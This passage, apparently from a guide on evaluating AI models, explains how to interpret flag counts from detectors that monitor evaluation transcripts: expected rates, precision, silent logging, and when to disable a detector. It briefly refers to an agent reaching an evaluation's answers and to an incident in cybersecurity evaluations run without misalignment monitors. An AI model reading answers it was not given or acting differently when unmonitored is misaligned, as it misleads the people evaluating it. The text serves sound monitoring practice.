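Between these tests, a change in the number of flags can be a sign that something else has changed. In the internal evaluation, the team expects about 120 flags in 2,000 runs and, if the runs are independent, between about 99 and 141 in 95% of batches. If a new model produces 180 flags and d is 0.87, prevalence may have risen from 2% to 5.6%, in which case 54% of the flags are right, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 4.3% to 7.4%, in which case 19% are right. Reading 30 randomly chosen flags should be enough to tell which, since about 16 would be right in the first case and six in the second.

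A new detector should log its flags silently until the evaluator knows its false-alarm rate. Silent logging also makes sense when precision is too low for anyone to act on single flags but the totals are informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags over the course of training to spot new behaviours and regressions. With d = 0.87 and f = 0.05, a rise in prevalence from 2% to 6% raises the number of flags in 2,000 runs from about 133 to 198. That increase is larger than chance would explain, even though only about a quarter of the flags are correct at 2% prevalence. The evaluator still has to check a sample of the flagged runs, because the increase may instead come from the tested model adopting a style that causes more false alarms.

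Switching a detector off is the right choice when d is no higher than f and recalibration doesn't help, or when another detector finds the same defects with fewer false alarms. It is also reasonable once the evaluator has removed the cause of the defects, for instance by moving the answers out of the agent's reach. If the only problem is a shortage of reviewers, logging flags silently is usually better because people can examine them later, although running a language model on every transcript still costs money.

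Some evaluations run without monitoring. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active. When a detector is off, the evaluator should say so alongside the results, because readers may otherwise take the absence of flags as evidence that the runs are sound.
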